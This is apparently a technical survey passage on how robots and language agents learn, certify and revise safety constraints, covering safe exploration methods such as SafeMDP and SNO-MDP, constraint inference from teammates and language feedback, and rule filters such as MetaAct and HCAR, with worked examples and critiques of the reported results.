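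The method assumes that a nudge points, on average, towards a better balance between the task and safety, and that the person gives it while the plan is still safe. Both assumptions rule out some possible values of the weights. The robot uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set as its weights. With $r$ weights, the next nudge removes at least $1/r$ of that set's volume, whatever the nudge's direction.

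In a simulated pendulum test with two weights, a program that knew the true constraint generated the nudges, and each one at least halved the set. The learner needed about 12 nudges on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the strength of each nudge. The theoretical limit is 16, though Xie and colleagues give 17.28, apparently because they left out a factor of $\pi$. In further tests, people used tens of corrections to teach simulated robots and a real arm that poured water.

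If the true weights lie outside the range the robot considers, its estimates drift towards the edge of that range, and the method reports failure. In a pendulum test with out-of-range weights, it stopped after seven nudges. The test did not cover a missing feature. The method also deletes hypotheses outright, so one wrong key press can remove the true weights.

### Inferring a constraint from a teammate

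Robots can learn from each other in a similar way. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two robots carrying furniture when only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter changes its planned action as little as possible to keep it safe. Its teammate compares the planned and actual actions and works out where the obstacle must be.

Suppose the obstacle is a circle with a radius of one metre. The safety margin is the squared distance from its centre minus the squared radius, and the filter lets the robot use up at most half of it per step. Three metres from the centre, the margin is 8, so the next step must leave at least 4, which means the robot must stay at least 2.24 metres from the centre. If the robot had planned to go closer, the filter changes its move, and a teammate can calculate the centre from that change, the rule and the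 radius long before either robot touches the obstacle.

In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles, the robots averaged 0.1 collisions per run and the learner discovered 90 per cent of the obstacles. When the filter reacted only at the obstacle's edge, collisions rose to 5.6 per run and discovery fell to 19 per cent, mainly because the learner had already collided by the time its teammate reacted. The method also worked on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. It reduces false discoveries by ignoring changes below a noise threshold. However, the learner has to know the obstacle's shape and what its teammate would have done without the obstacle.

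*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a partner's constraints from earlier joint work. For two mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight, on a scale where zero means every entry is right. The method prepares a robot for a new partner but doesn't update the robot's beliefs during the new task.

### Constraints that sensors can't see, and constraints that change

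A laser sensor can't detect that a rug is expensive and should be avoided. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a person tell the robot about such constraints while it acts. A vision-language model, which links words to parts of an image, finds the described object in the robot's camera view. The robot then adds that area to its forbidden zones and recalculates where it can safely go.

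In a simulated home gym, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the true size, while a vaguer command produced one about four times too large. The update only adds areas, so the robot can't use later evidence to shrink an oversized zone. Nguyen and colleagues' learner also only adds obstacles. The corridor update can relax a constraint because it accepts evidence of safety as well as danger.

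But the corridor update assumes that the constraint never changes. Liu and colleagues point out that most ICRL methods learn fixed constraints from recordings, whereas a safe distance between cars depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather. They list online ICRL as a promising research direction. It would keep refining constraints from new observations, and they suggest using models that track sequences over time. Much recent work has instead tried to learn without interaction, but this can still involve violations. Zhang and colleagues note that ICSDICE, an offline method, still needs recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint.

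If someone moves the barrier in the corridor from 8 to 6 after the robot has seen that 7 is safe, the robot will keep treating 7 as safe even though it no longer is. The robot could let old observations expire, which would gradually restore its caution. How quickly they should expire depends on how often barriers move, which the robot can't learn from demonstrations recorded around a fixed barrier.

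## Enlarging a safe region without leaving it

A robot that can measure how safe its current position is can find the limit of a constraint without breaking it. It can start somewhere known to be safe, use each measurement to prove that nearby places are safe too, and enter only those. BEAR and PCSE, by contrast, explore wherever the cost estimate is least certain, even if that means entering a forbidden state.

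*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) presents an algorithm of this kind called SNO-MDP. It extends SafeMDP, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). In both, every state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, which might depend on how steep the ground is there. A hard constraint limits the agent to states where $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The agent knows where each action leads. It doesn't know $g$, but it gets a noisy reading of $g(s)$ when it visits $s$.

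### Certification by smoothness

Readings at one place say something about the next only if safety changes gradually. Both papers assume that $g$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. (Local generalisation is a similar assumption about copying a mentor's actions.) If the value at $s'$ is at least $l(s')$, then any state $s$ with

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

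must be safe, where $d$ is the distance between the two.

Suppose an agent stands at position 0 of a corridor, the safety threshold is 0, and the value can fall by at most 0.2 per step. An exact reading of 0.6 at position 0 certifies positions up to 3, where the value must be at least 0. The agent walks to position 3 and measures 0.4, which certifies positions 4 and 5. The region grows because this reading was better than the worst case of 0, which would have certified nothing new.

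All of this depends on $L$. If the value could really fall by 0.3 per step, it might be −0.3 at position 3. The agent would then violate the constraint by going there, and it could not have detected this from the reading at position 0.

### Noise, thin margins and gaps

Suppose that readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the agent subtracts two standard deviations as a safety margin. A reading of 0.6 gives a lower bound of 0.4, which certifies positions only up to 2. Averaging four readings raises the bound to 0.5, but position 3 requires a bound of 0.6. The agent has to move to position 2 and measure again. If it reads 0.5 there, its lower bound is 0.3, and it can go on to position 3.

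SafeMDP and SNO-MDP combine all the readings with a Gaussian process, as GP-ACL does with contacts. With estimate $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the confidence interval after $t-1$ readings is

$$\mu_{t-1}(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s),$$

where a larger $\beta_t$ makes the agent more cautious. The algorithms keep only the values that lie in every interval so far. The lower bound $l_t$ can therefore never fall, and the certified region never shrinks. This also means that later readings can't withdraw a mistaken certificate.

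Some safe positions stay out of reach because the margins next to them are too small. A position with a value of 0.15 is safe, but it can't be used to certify the next position, since the value could drop by 0.2 in one step. On a finer grid, with steps half as long, the value can fall by only 0.1 per step, so 0.15 is enough.

An unsafe gap is a harder limit on exploration. Suppose positions 6 and 7 are unsafe and everything from position 8 onwards is safe. To certify position 8 from position 5, the agent would need a value of 0.6 at position 5. But position 6 has a value below 0, so the value at position 5 must be below 0.2. Any reading high enough to certify the far side would also certify the gap, which is impossible because the gap is unsafe. Even with a map showing that position 8 is safe, the agent would still have to cross the gap to reach it.

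### A way back

An agent can also get stuck in a state that is otherwise safe. Skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift for this reason, even if the valley itself is harmless. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses this example and includes the ability to return in its definition of safety. For example, an exploration plan has a safety level of 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least 0.9.

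The agent needs a single return plan that works despite its uncertainty. If it knows that one of two paths leads home but not which one, the trip may be unsafe even though a way back exists. Safety in this sense must also be judged for whole plans, because the same action can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average of the possible models and subtract a penalty for uncertain moves. In one small grid, a move had a one-in-five chance of leaving the agent stranded, and the penalty doubled the estimate of that risk.

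They tested the method on a map of Mars covering two square kilometres, where the rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy, compared with 7,680 for an explorer with a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 for one with a level of 0.7. The safety condition helped exploration here because a rover that avoids getting stuck can keep exploring. The gain at 0.7 is less reassuring, since that level tolerates a 30 per cent chance that the rover will be unable to return.

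SafeMDP can check the return trip more cheaply because it assumes that every action has a single, known result. Let $S_t$ be the states that satisfy the smoothness test. The agent may visit only

$$\mathcal X_t=\big\{s\in S_t:\ s\text{ is at most one move from }\mathcal X_{t-1}\text{ and has a path through }S_t\text{ back to }\mathcal X_{t-1}\big\}.$$

The path back may use certified states that the agent has never visited. For example, a rover could drop off a ledge if the ground below and a ramp back up are both certified.

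### Where to measure next

To avoid wasting time measuring everything in the certified region, SafeMDP considers only "expanders", states where a reading at the top of the confidence interval would certify at least one new state. It chooses the expander with the widest interval and takes the shortest safe path there.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was set at 25. SafeMDP took 525 measurements and explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that ignored expanders was also safe but explored only a small part of that area. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge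 of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

### Expanding first, earning later

SafeMDP learns where it is safe to go but ignores reward. SNO-MDP first expands the certified region as SafeMDP does, while also measuring the reward, which is also unknown in advance. In a second stage, it fixes the region and looks for the policy with the most reward inside it.

In the second stage, the agent plans as if each state had the highest reward that its readings make plausible. If a state is worse than estimated, the estimate falls and the agent goes elsewhere. This is a standard way to balance trying new states against using good ones, and it can't violate a constraint as long as the region is actually safe. If the reward is known, as in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, this stage is ordinary planning.

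Expanding the region until every expander has a narrow interval can take a long time, and much of the new territory may not lead to more reward. SNO-MDP therefore has an optional test called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety). The test uses a second, optimistic region, which contains every state that might still turn out to be safe and reachable, and treats all of these states as safe. It gives each uncertified state its highest plausible reward and each certified state its lowest. If the best policy still never leaves the certified region, further expansion can't lead to a better policy, so the agent stops expanding.

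For example, suppose the agent has certified positions 0 to 5 of the corridor and only position 6 is in doubt. Position 2 gives a reward of at least 0.8 per step, the other certified positions give at least 0.2, the agent may stay where it is, and $\gamma=0.9$. From position 5, walking back to position 2 and staying there is worth

$$0.2+0.9\times0.2+0.9^2\times\frac{0.8}{1-0.9}=6.86 .$$

If position 6 can give at most 0.6 per step, staying there is worth at most 6, so the agent would return to position 2 and ES² ends the expansion. If position 6 might give 1 per step, staying there could be worth 10, so the agent keeps expanding. It does so even from position 2, where staying is worth 8 and walking to position 6 only 7.83, because ES² requires the best policy to stay inside the certified region from every certified state.

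Treating every doubtful state as safe is often too optimistic. A variant called P-ES² weights each move by the probability that the next state is safe and assigns the remaining probability to an imaginary state with no reward. This stops the expansion earlier but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

It can stop too early partly because the formula counts the same risk again at every step. Suppose position 6 might give 1 per step and is safe with probability 0.8. If the formula counted the risk once, settling there would be worth 8, still more than 6.86. But P-ES² multiplies by 0.8 each time the agent stays there, although a position that is safe once is safe every time. Entering position 6 is then worth at most 5.4, so the agent stops expanding. Neither test affects safety, because both only decide when to stop.

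### Guarantees and their conditions

Wachi and Sui prove that, with probability at least $1-\Delta$, SNO-MDP never enters an unsafe state in either stage. After enough steps, its region contains everything that readings accurate to within $\epsilon$ could certify, and nothing that perfect readings couldn't. The number of steps is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\Gamma_t}\ge\frac{C\,|\bar R_0|\,D}{\epsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_g^{-2})},$$

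where $|\bar R_0|$ is the number of states that perfect readings could certify, $D$ is the longest travel time between two states, $\sigma_g$ measures the noise, and $\Gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ readings could reveal about $g$.

On a 40-by-30 grid where every cell is safely reachable, with $\sigma_g=0.075$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the right side is about 12.6 million, so the bound would exceed 12 million steps even if $\beta_t\Gamma_t$ were only 1.

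A second theorem guarantees that, after that many steps, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most $\Delta$ times the highest possible value, plus a term for the agent's remaining uncertainty about the reward. With $\Delta=0.05$, the first term alone allows a loss of 5 per cent of the highest possible value. A third theorem gives the same kind of guarantee when ES² ends the expansion early. Here, "optimum" means the best policy within the safely reachable region, so missing rewards that can only be reached through unsafe states doesn't count as a loss.

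The safety guarantee requires a safe starting region, deterministic and known transitions, a correct $L$, bounded noise, and a bound $B$ on how irregular $g$ can be. The intervals also have to be wide enough. SafeMDP's theorem uses

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ has the same role as $\Gamma_t$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a violation. For 525 readings, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the lower bound would lie almost 490 standard deviations below the estimate, and the agent would hardly ever certify anything. Wachi and Sui use a newer formula,

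$$\beta_t=B+\sigma_g\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\Delta)\big)} .$$

With $\sigma_g=0.075$, $\Gamma=100$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the second term is only about 1.1, so the width depends mostly on $B$, which someone has to supply before the agent starts exploring.

In their experiments, both teams set $\beta$ to 2 instead. Turchetta and colleagues explain that this aims for safety at each step, not over the whole run. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process and used $L$ only to find expanders. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) certifies states the same way where actions have random results, and notes that this approximates certification by smoothness with suitable Gaussian process settings. The experiments are therefore evidence that a less cautious version can work, but they don't test the theorems.

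### A random grid and a piece of Mars

Wachi and Sui compare SNO-MDP with SafeMDP and with SafeExpOpt-MDP, which they and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018). SafeExpOpt-MDP balances exploring safety, exploring reward and collecting reward throughout, rather than in separate stages. It visits a new state only if doing so would reveal enough about the reward it could earn.

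The synthetic test used a 20-by-20 grid with random, smooth reward and safety functions. After switching to its second stage, SNO-MDP earned as much reward as an agent given both functions from the start. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck with a mediocre policy because it hadn't expanded the safe region far enough. No method took an unsafe action. However, the agent could measure the safety of neighbouring cells before entering them, so it depended less on the smoothness assumption.

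The Mars test used real terrain on a 40-by-30 grid and an artificial reward. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees were unsafe. The table gives total reward as a share of what an agent with full knowledge earned.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
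| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |
| Reward and safety known | 1.00 | 0 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less reward than the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, so its advantage came from early stopping. P-ES² did slightly better than ES², although its theoretical guarantees are weaker. The results are single figures with no measure of spread. The zero violation counts don't distinguish the methods, since all of them expand the safe region cautiously and the comparison included no agent that ignored safety.

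### Starting from demonstrations

The agent needs a safe place to start, and demonstrations can supply one. On the nine-cell grid, the expert's walk shows that five cells are safe, but not how far their values exceed the threshold. SafeMDP uses the threshold as the lower bound for its starting states, so the agent can't use them to certify other states as safe until it has taken a reading.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the value can change by at most 0.2 per move, and the agent measures 0.3 at (1,2). This proves, without a query or a risky step, that (1,3) is safe, which the demonstration had left open. The measurement doesn't settle whether (3,3), which is three moves away, is safe.

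Not every set of demonstrations makes a valid starting region. SafeMDP's theorem requires a safe path in both directions between any two starting states. A demonstration fails this requirement if the expert drops off a ledge and has no safe way back up, and two demonstrations fail it if an unsafe gap separates them. The starting region may also contain an unsafe state if the expert made a mistake.

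A learner can also start from a cautious policy instead of a set of states. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* with an algorithm called SOOPER, which handles soft constraints in continuous environments. They mention safe learning from demonstrations as one possible source of the policy. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. The agent takes the action if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent may take an action whose pessimistic remaining cost is 5, but not 7.

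The agent plans in a learned model where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy takes over. Its reward at that point is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn, which encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that earns more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every learning episode if the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model. They report that SOOPER did better than other methods on both safety and reward in simulation, and they also ran it on a real robot. They note that methods for finite sets of states, including SafeMDP, require too much computation in complex environments.

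### Rules that give no warning

These methods need a measurement that gets worse as the agent approaches danger. Slope, temperature and distance to a wall can all serve this purpose, but many constraints inferred from demonstrations have no such measurement. For example, the grass on either side of a property line looks the same to a sensor, so a robot may get no signal that it has crossed the line until somebody complains.

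Suppose every permitted place has a value of 1 and every forbidden place has a value of −1. The value can then fall by 2 in a single step, so a reading of 1 doesn't guarantee that even the next cell is safe, and the agent never leaves its starting region. If it assumes a smaller $L$, it can move on, but its safety guarantees no longer hold. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without some such regularity.

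An inferred cost function doesn't supply the missing signal, because it is an estimate of the rule and can be smooth and confident where the demonstrations contain no evidence. When a rule has no physical warning sign, a person has to supply the signal, for example by answering a query before the agent moves.

### Constraints that drift

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP assume that a certified state stays safe. If the limits move slowly, a learner can allow for this with a margin. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, study a learner that chooses an action $x_t$ in each round and then sees the constraint function $g_t$ for that round. Here an action is allowed if $g_t(x_t)\le 0$. The function changes by at most $\delta$ per round, so if the learner chooses an action with $g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le 0$, then

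$$g_t(x_t)\le g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le 0,$$

and it never violates the constraint.

If a barrier in the corridor is at 8 and moves by at most 0.5 per round, the robot can safely go as far as 7.5 in the next round. A robot that looked only every fourth round would have to stay below 6 by the end of those four rounds. If the speed of change is known, it suggests how quickly old observations should expire.

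Solving the full problem with this margin in every round is slow, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a faster algorithm. It penalizes approaching the limit, raising the penalty sharply when the margin gets too small and lowering it gently otherwise. Both versions have regret of order $\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)T}$ after $T$ rounds, where $V_f$ and $V_g$ are upper bounds on the total change in the losses and the constraints. If the losses are fixed and the constraint keeps moving by up to $\delta$ each round, $V_g=\delta T$ and the bound on the average regret per round is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. This bound shrinks over time only if the constraint becomes more stable.

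The guarantee also requires a known safe first action and convex constraints, and the learner must know the whole constraint function after every round, not just its value at the chosen action. The learner can choose any action in the next round, so it never has to ensure that it can return to an earlier one. A sudden change, such as a new law taking effect at midnight, violates the central assumption.

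### When the limits are known but the dynamics are not

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, an algorithm that is given the set of safe states and has to learn the dynamics, whereas SNO-MDP is given the dynamics and has to learn which states are safe.

It trains a neural network to predict the next state and trains a policy along with it. To find out how far the predictions can be trusted, it uses conformal prediction. The researchers run the finished policy about 1,000 times, compare the predicted states with the actual ones, and choose error margins that would have covered 90 per cent of the runs. Then, for each of 2,000 new starting states, they check whether the predicted path, widened by these margins, ever touches an unsafe state. If a share $v$ of $N$ starts passes the check, the certified probability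 that a run stays safe is

$$\left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of runs that the margins may miss and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starts.

With the settings used, $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the certified probability can't exceed 83 per cent even if every starting state passes the check. The theorem also assumes that the 90 per cent coverage holds for each starting state separately, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average. If coverage failed mainly for starting states that had passed the check, the true probability could be lower than the certified one.

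In seven simulated tasks, ReCORS generally had the strongest certificates among policies that also performed the task. On a pole-balancing task, it certified at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while the other methods had no useful certificate beyond 20 steps. Two other methods matched it on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay nearly still. In longer runs, ReCORS very rarely violated the constraints.

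The certificate applies only to the finished policy. ReCORS collects its first data with random actions and later data with unfinished policies, so it can violate the constraint while it learns. It also assumes that the agent can observe the complete state. An inferred constraint could define the set of safe states, but if that set wrongly included an unsafe state, ReCORS could certify a policy that passes through it.

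## Adding and withdrawing explicit rules in a running system

A wrong constraint is easier to correct if people can read it. The corridor robot stores its constraint as a range of possible positions for a barrier, and RLSF stores its constraint as the weights of a neural network. Other systems keep a list of separate rules and can add, test or withdraw a rule without changing the others.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such rules for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, here in text-based simulations. In some of the school science tasks in one simulation, ScienceWorld, the agent has to focus on the thermometer before the object under test, and the wrong order can end the episode immediately. The agent broke this rule in 70 per cent of episodes, whether or not its instructions included it. MetaAct instead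 removes the forbidden action from the agent's options until the agent has met the rule's condition.

### From failures to candidate rules

MetaAct shows a language model recordings of failed and successful episodes of the same kind of task and asks it to propose rules. The model fills in a form with the type of rule, the actions or objects it covers, and a message for the agent to read when the rule blocks something. A fixed compiler then turns the form into a filter, so the model doesn't write program code.

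Rules come in six types. One sets the order of two kinds of action, as with the thermometer. Three stop the agent from repeating an action that changed nothing, redoing something it has already done, or going back to a place it has visited since a certain action. The last two use the goal, one to work out what a vague phrase such as "the substance" refers to and the other to limit an action to relevant objects. A failure that fits none of these types can't become a rule.

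Including successful episodes matters because an action that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. In an early test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model was given only failures and proposed a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of successful episodes.

### Replaying old episodes

MetaAct tests a rule before deploying it by running the filter over the recordings and listing the actions it would have blocked. This requires no new episodes or calls to the language model. Written advice can't be tested this way, because its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

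For a filter $g$, the test uses two main quantities:

$$\text{cov}(g)=\frac{\text{failed episodes in which }g\text{ blocks an action}}{\text{all failed episodes}},\qquad \text{eff}(g)=\frac{\text{effective actions that }g\text{ blocks}}{\text{all effective actions}} .$$

An action counts as effective if it changed what the agent observed and the episode succeeded or at least scored well. MetaAct deploys the filter if coverage is at least 0.3, it blocks at most 15 per cent of effective actions, and its blocking rate on successful episodes alone is at most 10 per cent. If the filter fails, the model gets examples of the effective actions the filter blocked and the wasted ones it missed, and tries again, for up to three rounds. MetaAct also tries combining new rules with earlier ones. When it compares the options, a rise of one percentage point in blocked effective actions outweighs a gain of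 three points in coverage.

A limit on the share of blocked actions can still allow a rule that blocks an essential step. Suppose each good episode has 20 effective actions, one of which is focusing on the object under test. A rule against focusing on it would block only 5 per cent of effective actions but make the task impossible. The separate limit for successful episodes could reject this rule if it counted whole episodes, but ScienceWorld had so few successes that removing this limit changed nothing.

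Coverage shows that the filter would have intervened in a failed episode, but not that the episode would then have succeeded. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes an alternative that runs the agent once with the current rules and again with the trial rules. This shows what happens after a block, but it requires new episodes, which could cause harm outside a simulator.

### Scores and violations

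With the filter, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 70 per cent to zero on ScienceWorld and from 40 to 1 per cent on WebShop. Task scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points respectively. Providing the same rules as written advice also made almost no difference to violations on WebShop.

Violations fell partly by definition, because the researchers counted them with the same filter that blocks them. On ScienceWorld, they also counted only violations of the rules about focusing. With all the rules included, the filtered agent had 78 apparent violations, all from repeatedly looking around. The scores and a comparison with filters that the researchers wrote by hand are better evidence that the rules help. On WebShop, the learned and hand-written filters agreed on all 1,307 test actions. For the focusing rules on ScienceWorld, the learned filter blocked 81 per cent of the actions that the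 hand-written one did, and no others.

The main comparison includes two more simulations, TextCraft, where the agent crafts items, and ALFWorld, which has household tasks.

| Simulation | Episodes | MetaAct | Best other published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 60 | Score 62.1 | 54.6 |
| WebShop | 100 | Score 62.1 | 61.7 |
| TextCraft | 60 | Score 97.5 | 98.3 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 95.5% success | 95.5% |

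Only the ScienceWorld result is a clear lead. On ALFWorld, MetaAct produced no rules because the agent rarely failed, so rules did not contribute to its success there. The ScienceWorld score, however, comes from the best of three runs. In that run, the learned rules beat the hand-written ones by 6.8 points, but in the other two they scored 1.4 and 3.4 points lower.

MetaAct can also learn while the agent works. Over 100 consecutive shopping episodes, starting with no rules, the agent broke a rule in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 31 per cent for an agent that didn't learn and 35 per cent for one that collected written lessons. But MetaAct learns from failures, so the agent has to make a mistake before a rule can prevent it from happening again, though in a simulator the only consequence is a failed episode.

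### How well replay predicts harm

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether replay identifies rules that block useful actions. The best predictor was the share of effective actions a rule blocked, which was higher for a randomly chosen harmful rule than for a randomly chosen harmless one 96.6 per cent of the time (AUROC 0.966). The rate of harmful blocking was 6.5 per cent for accepted rules and 23.1 per cent for rejected ones.

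They measured harm by replaying a second set of recordings, so the AUROC shows that blocking in some recordings predicts blocking in others, but not how well the agent copes after a block. On ScienceWorld, the agent found an allowed action within two more tries only 35 per cent of the time, even when it saw the exact rule it had just broken.

The ablation removes one part of the method at a time:

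| Version | Coverage | Harmful blocking | Episodes with a violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.211 | 0 | 16.7% | 50.8 |
| Only failures shown to the model | 0.189 | 0 | 22.9% | 47.6 |
| No counterexamples after a rejection | 0.211 | 0 | 22.9% | 50.7 |
| No combining of rules | 0.189 | 0 | 29.2% | 47.4 |
| No replay checks | 0.433 | 0.069 | 22.9% | 48.4 |

Without replay checks, coverage doubles, but the filter starts to block useful actions and the score falls. This supports testing rules before deployment, but the scores differ by only two or three points, which is less than the variation between runs. The 16.7 per cent in the first row and the headline figure of zero come from different evaluations.

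### Refuting a rule with one question

MetaAct starts with no rules and adds them after failures, while HCAR, the system of Balafas and colleagues, starts with too many and uses queries to remove the false ones. HCAR lists the patterns shared by five valid solutions to a problem, such as five acceptable timetables, but some of these patterns are coincidences.

In the paper's example, HCAR learns the rules of 4-by-4 Sudoku from two solved grids. It correctly infers that each row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain four different digits. But if both grids happen to have four different digits on the main diagonal, it incorrectly infers that this is also a rule.

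To test the diagonal rule, HCAR uses a constraint solver to find a grid that breaks it but satisfies every validated rule and every other suspect rule. The rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321 form such a grid, since its diagonal is 1, 4, 4, 1. HCAR then asks the user whether the grid is valid. The user says yes, so HCAR deletes the diagonal rule.

A single "yes" removes a rule, but a "no" is weaker evidence because the grid might break some other rule that HCAR hasn't listed. A classifier trained on other problems estimates each rule's initial probability of being true. By the paper's formula, a "no" raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.67, although the paper's worked example gives about 0.75. HCAR accepts a rule at 0.9, so a rule that starts at 0.6 needs six "no" answers.

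A deleted rule may have been nearly right. Suppose five quantities never added up to more than 20 in the examples, but the true limit covers only four of them. After deleting the rule, HCAR tests versions that leave out the first, middle or last quantity. This works for upper limits on positive quantities, because leaving one out loosens the rule. It can't repair a false rule that at least three of four nurses must work at the weekend, because leaving out one nurse would require all three of the others to work, which is stricter. The paper nevertheless uses such a rule as an example of a successful repair.

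If the solver finds no suitable grid, HCAR accepts the rule without a query. This is harmless when true rules already imply the accepted rule, but false rules can also prevent each other from being tested. Suppose the candidate rules are $a+b=10$, $c+d=10$ and $a+b+c+d=20$. Any assignment that satisfies two of these satisfies the third, so HCAR can't test any of them and accepts all three, even if all are false.

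### Five scheduling and puzzle problems

Balafas and colleagues compared HCAR with a version that skips this refinement and goes straight to a standard query method for simple rules, such as a rule that two exams must be at different times. Both started from five examples. The table shows how many valid solutions each final set of rules accepted.

| Problem | Suspect rules | Rules kept | Valid solutions accepted, without refinement | With refinement | Questions, without | With |
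|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (9×9) | 49 | 27 | 82% | 100% | 450 | 808 |
| Football group draw | 27 | 19 | 71% | 100% | 61 | 251 |
| Exam timetable | 46 | 24 | 64% | 100% | 124 | 172 |
| Cloud computing allocation | 118 | 77 | 39% | 100% | 145 | 351 |
| Nurse roster | 68 | 26 | 33% | 100% | 189 | 275 |

Without refinement, the learned rules were far too strict, and on the nurse roster they rejected two thirds of valid solutions. Refinement fixed this but took 48 to 358 more questions. With 50 examples instead of five, the nurse roster needed only 75 questions in total. In earlier work, learning Sudoku entirely by asking took 6,672 questions.

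The 100 per cent figures come from samples of 100 solutions, so a set of rules that wrongly rejected 2 per cent of all solutions would still have a 13 per cent chance of a perfect result. A second table in the paper gives different question counts for the same five-example setting (858 for Sudoku, 452 for cloud computing and 423 for the nurse roster), and the paper does not explain the difference.

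These questions can't cause a violation, because the expert can judge a proposed roster without anyone carrying it out. But a wrong answer can delete a true rule, as in other methods that delete candidates outright, and the experiments assume that every answer is correct. If 21 true rules each need six questions and the expert wrongly says "yes" 1 per cent of the time, the probability that all 21 survive is only 28 per cent. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) reports the same weakness in another learner that asks questions.

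### An inspector that corrects the selection

Another problem with a long list of rules is that most of them don't apply to any given task. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store safety rules as sentences and train a small model to choose the ones that apply to the task and scene. GPT-5.5 then plans the robot's actions, and a second model, the inspector, checks the plan. If the plan is unsafe, the inspector drops rules that don't apply, adds missing ones and sends the corrected selection back to GPT-5.5. After three failed attempts, the robot calls for human help.

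The corrections also train the rule selector and the inspector, and any new rule goes into the library. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the selector found 37 per cent of the applicable rules, compared with 24 per cent for a search by similarity of meaning. The inspector judged 90 to 98 per cent of plans correctly, depending on the underlying model. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one only 35 to 67 per cent of the time.

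In the test of learning during deployment, the system worked through five groups of ten scenes. People confirmed that the final plan was safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes, respectively. The difference between three successes in the first group and five in the last could easily be chance, and each group contained different scenes, so there is little evidence yet that the system improves with use.

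The rule library only grows. If the inspector removes a rule from a plan, the selector learns not to choose it in similar scenes, but the rule stays in the library. The selector can therefore choose a false rule again in a different scene.

### Why needless rules survive

A needless rule is harder to discover than a missing one, which eventually causes a failure. If RLSF wrongly forbids a region, for example, the agent avoids it and so can't collect evidence that the region is safe.

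Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because a taster finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies how many mistakes a learner makes over $T$ decisions with this feedback when one rule from a known class is always right. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to $T$. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow as $\sqrt T$, or about a thousand mistakes in a million decisions.

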